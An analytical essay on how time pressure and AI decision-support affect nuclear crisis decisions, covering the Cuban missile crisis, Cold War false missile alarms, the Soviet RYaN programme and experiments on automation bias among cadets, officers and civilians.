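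Kennedy and Khrushchev were negotiating through slow channels. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter hinting that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate the letter and cable it in sections, and the last section reached Washington more than eleven hours after the embassy received it. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his embassy handed its coded cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev wanted a quick answer, he had Moscow radio broadcast his letters, which made the bargaining public. His tougher second letter, which demanded that American missiles leave Turkey, arrived that way on 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the first.

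The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It carried typed messages instead of voices, partly to avoid misheard or misunderstood speech and partly so that neither leader would have to answer at once. The hotline sped up communication between the governments while leaving leaders time to consider their replies. Most military decision-support software instead speeds up the analysis inside one government.

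Several events on 27 October happened outside the leaders' deliberations. A Soviet anti-aircraft crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, on the orders of local commanders who had not asked Moscow. Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory in the far north-east because of a navigation error, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. In the Atlantic, US warships that did not know a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. Witnesses disagree about how close its captain came to using the torpedo.

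The ExComm considered a military response only to the first of these. Robert Kennedy recalls that almost all the advisers at first wanted to attack the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president asked for proof that the aircraft had not crashed by accident and for a review of what each response might lead to, then decided against attacking the next day. This delay of a few hours probably mattered more than any hour of the previous week.

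Long crises are risky. If each day of a stand-off between armed forces has a 2 per cent chance of an incident that neither government can contain, the chance over six days is about 11 per cent. The days before 22 October were much safer because the two sides' forces were not yet confronting each other. A government therefore takes less risk if it deliberates before announcing anything than if it deliberates during a blockade.

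The crisis ended with a deadline. On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the bases. He called this a statement of fact, not an ultimatum, and said the missiles in Turkey would be gone soon after the crisis. Khrushchev accepted the next morning, after about as long as Germany had given Russia to answer its ultimatum in 1914. The short deadline did not cause a war, probably because Khrushchev could accept the terms and already wanted a way out.

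### Do slower crises end more peacefully?

The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the crises of 1914 and 1962 in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972). For 1914, he and his colleagues coded some 5,000 statements of perception in government documents. As war approached, leaders wrote more about the shortage of time, and they described their own governments as having no choice while assuming that their rivals still had several options. Kennedy's advisers, by contrast, worked to keep both their own options and Khrushchev's open. In an earlier study of 1962, Holsti, Richard Brody and Robert North examined 35 American, Soviet and Chinese documents. They found that Washington and Moscow read each other's moves fairly accurately and responded to restraint with restraint.

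Comparing 1914 with 1962 can't isolate the effect of time, because the two crises differed in other ways. Leaders in 1962 knew that a general war would be nuclear, and Kennedy had recently read Tuchman's book about how Europe had stumbled into war. Some leaders in 1914 wanted to fight, whereas neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev did.

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), by the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock, compares leaders' diplomatic messages from five crises. Two ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) and three did not (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). Integrative complexity measures how far a speaker recognises different sides of a question and relates them to each other, so a message that allows for only one point of view scores low. Leaders wrote less complex messages in the crises that led to war, and the difference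 grew as each crisis neared its climax.

This fits the idea that pressure narrows thinking, but the sample is only five crises, and the cause could run the other way. A government that has already decided to fight has little reason to write a subtle letter. Suedfeld and Tetlock measured what leaders sent to each other, which may differ from what they thought. The ExComm tapes are better evidence of what leaders thought, but no comparable recordings exist for 1914.

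The International Crisis Behavior project has a much larger collection of cases. *A Study of Crisis* (1997), by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, covers 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994, with 895 cases of a state in crisis. It is hard to test with these cases whether short deadlines lead to violence, because the project counts a state as being in crisis only if its leaders see a threat to basic values, a higher risk of fighting and a limited time to respond. Every case therefore includes some time pressure, which leaves no unhurried cases for comparison. The project also records how many days passed between the event that set off a crisis and the state's main response, but this is the time a government took, which may be much less than the time it had.

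The project found that states tend to answer violence with violence. A state that an enemy has just attacked will usually respond fast and by force, so quick responses would accompany fighting even if haste did not cause it. To find the effect of deadlines, researchers would have to compare crises with similar triggers, stakes and balances of power, and record what leaders believed about their deadline at the time. Even that comparison could mislead, because leaders help set the pace. A government that hopes to avoid war has reason to seek more time, as Kennedy did, and one that wants war may set a deadline it expects its rival to miss. Slow crises would then end peacefully more often even if the extra days had no effect.

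### Giving Kennedy an AI adviser

Wheeler and Holmes used two thought experiments, one on the missile crisis and one on a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, to try out their idea that pattern-finding software could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary of their article, adds that AI offers an unemotional view and could help leaders distinguish an adversary's motives. Wheeler and Holmes do not want software to decide. In their brief in the collection Erskine prepared, they warn that relying on it too much could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

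The tapes allow a rough test of whether AI would have sped up Kennedy's decisions. On the first evening, he could not understand why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba. He said it was as if the United States suddenly put a major number of missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." An AI adviser could have supplied that fact, but Bundy did so within seconds. Rusk had already passed on McCone's suggestion that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn what living near enemy missiles was like. By 20 October, Kennedy accepted that he would have to give up the missiles in Turkey if the Russians raised the matter. It took him four days to work out what to do with a fact he already had, and better pattern-finding might not have shortened that much.

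Software would probably have done worse at predicting the missiles. On 19 September the intelligence agencies advised that the Soviet Union would not base them in Cuba, since it had never based such missiles in an allied country and would think it too risky. Past Soviet conduct would have pointed a system trained on it to the same conclusion. McCone guessed correctly by asking why Khrushchev was sending so many anti-aircraft missiles to an island with nothing important to protect. Software could have helped if someone had told it to look for explanations of those shipments instead of estimating what the Soviet Union usually did.

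An AI system's advice would also have depended on the documents it was given. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that in 1962 people showed better sense than the doctrine of the day, which a machine might have followed. A model built on the Joint Chiefs' plans would probably have recommended bombing. One that also had the State Department's papers on allies and Berlin might have ranked a blockade higher, so the choice of documents would have settled part of the debate before the advisers met.

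Russ Berkoff, then a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, carried out a fuller version of the exercise in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (1997). He went through the decisions of Kennedy, the ExComm and the navy, including the ExComm's timeline for action, and asked how AI might have changed them. He concluded that AI would have improved decision-making, but this largely follows from his assumption that the software could reason and learn for itself.

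None of these exercises gives much weight to the timetable for the air strike. Today's targeting software is meant to quickly find launchers in photographs and match aircraft to them, work that took planners from Wednesday night until Saturday. With it, Kennedy might have had a finished plan on Wednesday, a day after saying that he would certainly take out the missiles. He might still have waited, because Taylor wanted complete photographs first, McNamara wanted the consequences in writing, and Rusk was worried about the allies. But Taylor would have lost his reason for waiting once the new photographs arrived, and McNamara and Rusk would have been arguing for delay against generals who were ready to strike.

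## Cold War warning computers and decisions in minutes

Kennedy had days to decide because the missiles in Cuba were not yet ready to fire, but a leader whose computers indicate that missiles are already in flight has minutes. Both superpowers built such computers during the Cold War, and both computer systems produced false warnings of attack.

### Where thirty minutes go

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in under ten minutes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how American officers checked for an attack. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors soon after launch. Radars then tracked the missiles themselves, which gave officers an independent check.

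Radars can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. The northern radars that the United States built around 1960 gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. A president who waited for that warning would have used up half the missile's flight time. After the president's decision, American ICBMs needed about seven minutes to reach high altitude, according to a 1975 RAND study that the National Security Archive (2019) describes. That left about eight minutes for officers to confer, brief the president and receive an order.

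Published estimates of the president's decision time fall in the same range. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts it at less than 10 minutes. An issue brief by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group, gives 12 at most, and the former missile officer Bruce Blair said roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Faster software could shorten the conference and the briefing, but not the time before a missile appears on radar.

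The deadline comes partly from policy, because it applies only if a government wants to be able to fire its land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. American planners call this option launch under attack. An internal critique from the Carter administration said that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed another way to ease the deadline, a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if sensors registered nuclear explosions and nobody could reach the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In principle, leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. The drawback was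 that the decision would rest with a few officers and a largely automatic system.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American officers assessed alarms in three kinds of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, saw a possible threat, senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a threat assessment conference. Only a missile attack conference would include the president.

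Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, and thousands more for routine reasons. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in that time, while *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counts five. Nobody ever called a missile attack conference. That record gave officers good reason to start from a low estimate of the chance of attack, as in the earlier example of the two warnings.

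| Date | What the system reported | What contradicted it | How far up it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers | Threat assessment conference and probably the national security adviser |
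| 26 September 1983 | Five American ICBMs | Five was too few for a real attack | Soviet army headquarters, as a malfunction |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile, possibly from a submarine | Its path led away from Russia | The Russian president |

In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got onto NORAD's live displays. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file, contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute they noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives NORAD's time as eight minutes. In the meantime,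 ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without Carter aboard.

Accounts conflict over whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered them to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says only that the missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, which Brown may not have counted as an alert.

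Brown also assured Carter that new rules on testing had made a repeat impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real on both 5 and 6 March 1980. Officers recognised the errors at once, partly because they knew tests were under way.

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. Six minutes after the first display, they showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's screens stayed clear for 12 minutes and then showed 200 missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in a communications computer was putting 2s in place of zeros. NORAD's screens received their data by another route and showed nothing, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

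Less than two minutes after the first display, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, since bombers on the ground would be easy targets. Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Still, they took 32 minutes to close the threat assessment conference, longer than an ICBM takes to arrive. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

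Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that during one of these alarms William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

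The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. and its false counts of 200 and 2,020 add up to roughly what Brzezinski heard. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation before calling the president. Having time for that check prevented a mistaken recommendation, even though he had stopped deliberating.

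Investigators disagreed about the danger. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO said the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis" and later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are convincing about how near anyone came to a launch, because no officer could have ordered one and the president didn't know about the alarms. But the alarms came in a fairly quiet period. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been jumpier, and gone further, during a serious quarrel with Moscow or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

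The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the American alert. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers starting up and respond in kind. An official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

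After June, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the sensors' data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. This added a deliberate step to a process designed for speed. Brown also worried that officers used to false alarms might ignore a real one.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. The system gave the alert its highest confidence level, according to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer at a command centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites.

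Petrov had less evidence than the American officers. Soviet radars had detected nothing, but they would not have seen a real attack so early in the missiles' flight either. He later told interviewers that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, and that he couldn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew the system was new and did not trust it. He became sure the alarm was false only when the time for the missiles to land had passed.

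Nazir and Imtiaz think that a Soviet strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack. Russian diplomats said in 2006 that Soviet leaders would never have launched on data from one system. Nazir and Imtiaz probably overstate the risk, because the radars could still have contradicted the satellites before the missiles were due. But the Russian assurance is hard to trust completely. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, after commanders mistook it for a spy plane.

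*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that Oko did not use machine learning, and suggests that automation bias could make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to suspect an error. Petrov could doubt Oko because he understood how it might fail, but an officer who receives a probability from a model whose workings nobody can reconstruct has less basis for doubt.

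The alarm of 25 January 1995 reached a higher level of command than any of these. The radar had correctly tracked a large research rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian defences before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

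Some specialists doubt that the alarm was as grave as Yeltsin made it sound. Russia was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, and Yeltsin had reason to advertise his forces' vigilance. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Of the four alarms, this is the only one that intelligence fusion might have prevented, by matching the diplomatic notice to the radar track.

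### A computer model of whether war was coming

RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", is the closest forerunner of AI advice on whether war is coming. It tried to detect Western preparations for a strike before any launch. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, monitored signs of a surprise attack through a worldwide network, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Its East German partner, the Stasi, helped.

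The programme was meant to give Soviet leaders more time. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in ten minutes or less. In a February 1983 instruction, the KGB supposed that 7 to 10 days might pass between a Western decision to attack and the order to fire. If agents could spot preparations during that time, Soviet leaders would have days to respond instead of minutes.

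The KGB's November 1984 catalogue listed 292 indicators. Some were military, such as the movement of warheads. Others concerned governments and civilian life, including leaders' travel, preparations to evacuate officials, and blood donation drives. Officers in London had orders to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours.

A secret 1990 report, released in 2015, described the computer model. It was written by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House. The model combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data into a single score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

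If the board's sources were right, the number measured Soviet weakness rather than American intentions. It was a warning of attack only on the assumption that the West would strike once it was strong enough. Brian Morra, a former US intelligence officer, says on SpyCast (2026) that the whole RYaN programme began from the premise that the West was going to strike first, and that agents had only to find out when and where. Because the programme assumed this from the start, neither the model's results nor the agents' reports could have shown that the premise was false.

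Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that colleagues sent Moscow alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. An AI system trained on such reports would learn from claims that officers had sent to comply with Moscow's requests, as well as from facts.

### How close Able Archer came

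From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs used new message formats to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. During the exercise, the KGB wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert, and suggested that one explanation might be preparations for a first strike. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness.

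American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 report disputed this and said that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* presents the report's release as proof that the scare was real.

Other historians, working from Stasi and other Warsaw Pact records, think the danger is largely a myth. On one reading, RYaN began in 1979 as a study of computers in intelligence work, did not operate until 1984 and may never have run fully, so it could not have raised an alarm over Able Archer. A Stasi (1984) note on talks with KGB experts that August gives this some support, since it describes the early-detection system as new. But the KGB had been sending its stations instructions about RYaN for years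 by then, so Moscow could have received frightening reports without a finished computer system.

The evidence favours a middle position, in which parts of Soviet intelligence and the armed forces were frightened but the political leadership did not prepare to attack. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital, and neither camp has produced a record of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussing a strike during the exercise. If that is right, RYaN raised fear without bringing leaders to a decision, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have decided faster.

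### Warnings that officers could check

In three of the four missile alarms, no head of government deliberated for even a minute. Officers and advisers found the error while staff were assessing the alarm, a stage that decision-support software now shortens. If an agency automated that stage to give its president more time to decide, it would still need the separate sensor feeds and people able to doubt the result.

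These cases probably make checking look more reliable than it is. There are only a few, governments chose what to disclose, and a failed check might have started a nuclear war that left nobody to record it. They also cover only decisions in which missiles may land within half an hour, whereas the leaders of 1962 and 1967 had days or weeks.

More time doesn't make every warning easier to check, though. Radar can settle within minutes whether missiles are in flight. The KGB used RYaN to judge what another government intended, and no sensor could settle that in 1983, however long the agency watched. Leaders deciding whether a rival is massing troops to attack or to bluff face the same kind of question, usually with days to consider it.

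## Experiments on how people use AI advice about force

The officers who caught the Cold War false alarms had good reasons to doubt what their screens showed, but nobody can know how many others would have done the same. Experiments can help because researchers choose when the advice is wrong and can show it to hundreds of people. They look for two opposite errors: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgement. Assaad and Williams argue that too much trust in a system would hurry decisions, while too little would use up the time it saved.

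### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets took an aircraft-recognition test in May 2025, and the public had taken the same test three years earlier. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these ten rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and the participant could change their answer.

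When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion is more common than bias. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials behind it roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Many of the people counted as rejecting good advice had probably kept an answer that was already right.

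It is unclear why the cadets did better. During practice they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, about the same as chance. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores and for how much each person knew about AI. Military training could explain it, and so could anything else distinctive about West Point, including how it selects students. The cadets also volunteered for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

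Cadets paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in training. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but officials would usually have to rely on the agency or company that built the system for that description.

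Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after seeing the AI's advice. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The advice was often right, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and these figures are only indirect evidence of who relies on AI too much. Ministers who have read a lot about AI but never tested a system may be among the most likely to switch, though that is a guess.

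Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. This is reasonable, but it means their results apply mainly to the people who prepare assessments.

### Officers and security experts

A larger military experiment found more distrust. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested a close copy of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike risked heavy harm to civilians. When the system explained its recommendations, they were less averse and weighed the recommendations more thoughtfully.

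This finding is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the early reports as probably wrong and attributes the results to the level of confidence in a target that commanders were willing to accept. The experiment and the reports could also both be right, because participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and no superior is counting how many targets they approve.

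In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what would make more senior officers trust military AI. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future American generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. Every officer rated nine versions of an imaginary war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against a rival of similar strength. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

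| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0 to 2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Use for collecting intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| Large contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

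The effect of civilian casualties was more than one point on the officers' five-point scale. Officers trusted the technology no more or less when China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it. This is slight evidence against the fear that competition will push armed forces into depending on AI, because officers might have trusted their own AI more if they thought a rival's AI obliged them to rely on it. But officers may use a system they distrust because they think they have no choice.

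Lushenko presents the study as one of strategic decisions, but in his scenario the war has already begun. He also acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a crisis.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, studied the decision to use force more directly. They ran two survey experiments that presented American national security experts with crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This is compatible with Lushenko's finding that officers trust AI more for intelligence than for strikes, because he compared uses of AI with one another, not with human analysts.

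When a rival's weapon killed American troops by accident, the experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. They may have held the rival responsible for fielding an unreliable weapon. These results suggest that a government that blames a machine to calm a crisis could make it worse.

Neither result measures how quickly people decide. An expert who hesitates over an AI analysis may ask for a human second opinion, which takes time, or may decide against force. The experiments also predate the spread of chatbots, and opinions of AI may have changed since. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that awareness of AI's risks might make decision-makers more careful about when to use it.

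### When time is short

In the aircraft test, the harder rounds allowed 7 seconds instead of 10 and also hid more of the aircraft. In the full sample of 9,000, people switched their answers about 3 percentage points more often in those rounds, but either the shorter time limit or the more hidden aircraft could have been the reason.

A medical experiment separates the two better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images after seeing an AI's estimate, sometimes under a time limit. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's figure, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that participants' confidence hardly changed under time pressure.

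The difference is statistically significant but small. Suppose a leader estimates a 10 per cent chance of attack and the software estimates 60. Moving 0.48 of the way gives 34 per cent, and moving 0.54 of the way gives 37. With the 40 per cent threshold from the earlier example, the leader would wait in both cases. The rise from 10 to 34 per cent, which is most of the change, comes from seeing the AI's figure at all.

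Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people relied heavily on AI whether or not they were in a hurry. They gave participants puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment with 485 participants, half had a 30-second limit for each puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The limit reduced accuracy overall. An accurate assistant partly offset this, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without the limit. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after mistakes.

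These participants seem far more trusting than the cadets, who seldom followed wrong advice even though they had only seconds to judge each aircraft. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap. A cadet could compare the wings and tail with a guide, but someone estimating a percentage has nothing similar to check against and can always move partway toward the adviser's estimate. Judging whether a rival intends to attack is more like estimating a percentage.

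The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether it comes before or after people see the AI's suggestion. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to study the problem before seeing its suggestion, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Some interfaces withhold the suggestion until users have given their own answer. In the 96-hour crisis described earlier, leaders had 48 hours to form their own views while the staff worked, then 24 hours to question the recommendation. With AI, they would see a recommendation after 12 hours and have 60 hours to question it. The studies imply that having less time beforehand would make leaders rely more on AI and having more time afterwards would make them rely on it less, but they don't show which effect would be stronger.

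In pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), many people said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. If leaders split the same way, a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few of them, and the outcome of a crisis would depend on which kind of leader was in office.

Some researchers treat it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure this reliance, cites seven earlier studies for the effect. Its experiment gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours for coding tasks. The test relied on the assumption that a valid measure would be higher for the hurried group, so it adds little evidence for the effect. But experiments that last hours are rare, and they are closer to the pace of staff work than those that last seconds.

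Time pressure probably makes people rely on AI somewhat more, but they rely on it a good deal even when they have time.

### How long people take to decide

Researchers designed these experiments on force to measure choices and trust, so the better evidence on time comes from studies of other topics. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four groups totaling just over 300 people. One group saw only an AI's prediction, and the others also read explanations written by a language model. The group with the most persuasive text took much longer to answer than the others, although times varied widely. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, so it excluded any reading people did before then.

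The extra time did not produce better decisions. The type of explanation affected how much people relied on the AI, but the groups were about equally accurate. Likewise, a leader who spends an extra hour on a persuasive briefing may not understand the problem any better. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether using AI saved time overall.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. If leaders behave like this, a confident forecast could shorten their deliberation even if they say they don't trust AI.

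High stakes might instead make people decide more slowly. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an experiment in which paid online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, started from the hypothesis that people under pressure would take longer to be careful. The pressure came from time limits and the prospect of losing money. A crisis combines a deadline with enormous stakes, so leaders could feel pressure both to hurry and to hesitate, and an experiment with small payments is weak evidence of which pressure would have more effect.

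Leaders may also spend time questioning the system itself, as experts did in the Carnegie Endowment (2024) workshop when the organisers offered them an imaginary AI adviser.

### From one person to a cabinet

Researchers randomly assign who receives wrong advice or has less time, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to that one change. This works best for tasks with a right answer. Every aircraft in the West Point test was friendly or hostile, and participants learned from practice rounds how well they could tell them apart, but leaders deciding whether to go to war have no such practice.

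Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18s, because the computer flies the launch more safely than they can. She argues that putting a human in charge of a machine is not a safeguard by itself, and that armed forces can limit over-reliance through testing and training. Her argument is convincing for catapult launches, which the navy can test repeatedly. Forecasts of a rival's intentions cannot be tested this way, so nobody can tell whether a leader who follows one is trusting it too much.

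When the stakes are real, people have erred both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting their correct output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes air-defence accidents among its case studies. Horowitz and Kahn describe two from 2003, in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, partly because crews routinely left the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

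Participants who scored perfectly in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time. Confidence makes people less likely to take advice, whether it is good or bad. Leaders who have come through several crises may be confident even if that experience has little bearing on the next one.

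The aircraft test also gave very simple advice, either friend or enemy. Erskine and Miller worry that language models imitate deliberation so well that leaders may mistake their output for reasoned, even ethical, judgement. If they are right, tests with one-word advice will underestimate how far a leader might defer to a fluent written briefing.

A government also has many people who can object. If three officers checked a false warning separately and each had an 8 per cent chance of accepting it, as the cadets did with wrong advice, all three would accept it only about once in 2,000 cases. But real officers see one another's approvals, and the second may check less carefully because the first has already signed. Their procedures may also require them to trust the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that an order to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies could cause errors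 unrelated to any individual's bias, and suggests testing this on teams.

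## Simulated crises played by people and by language models

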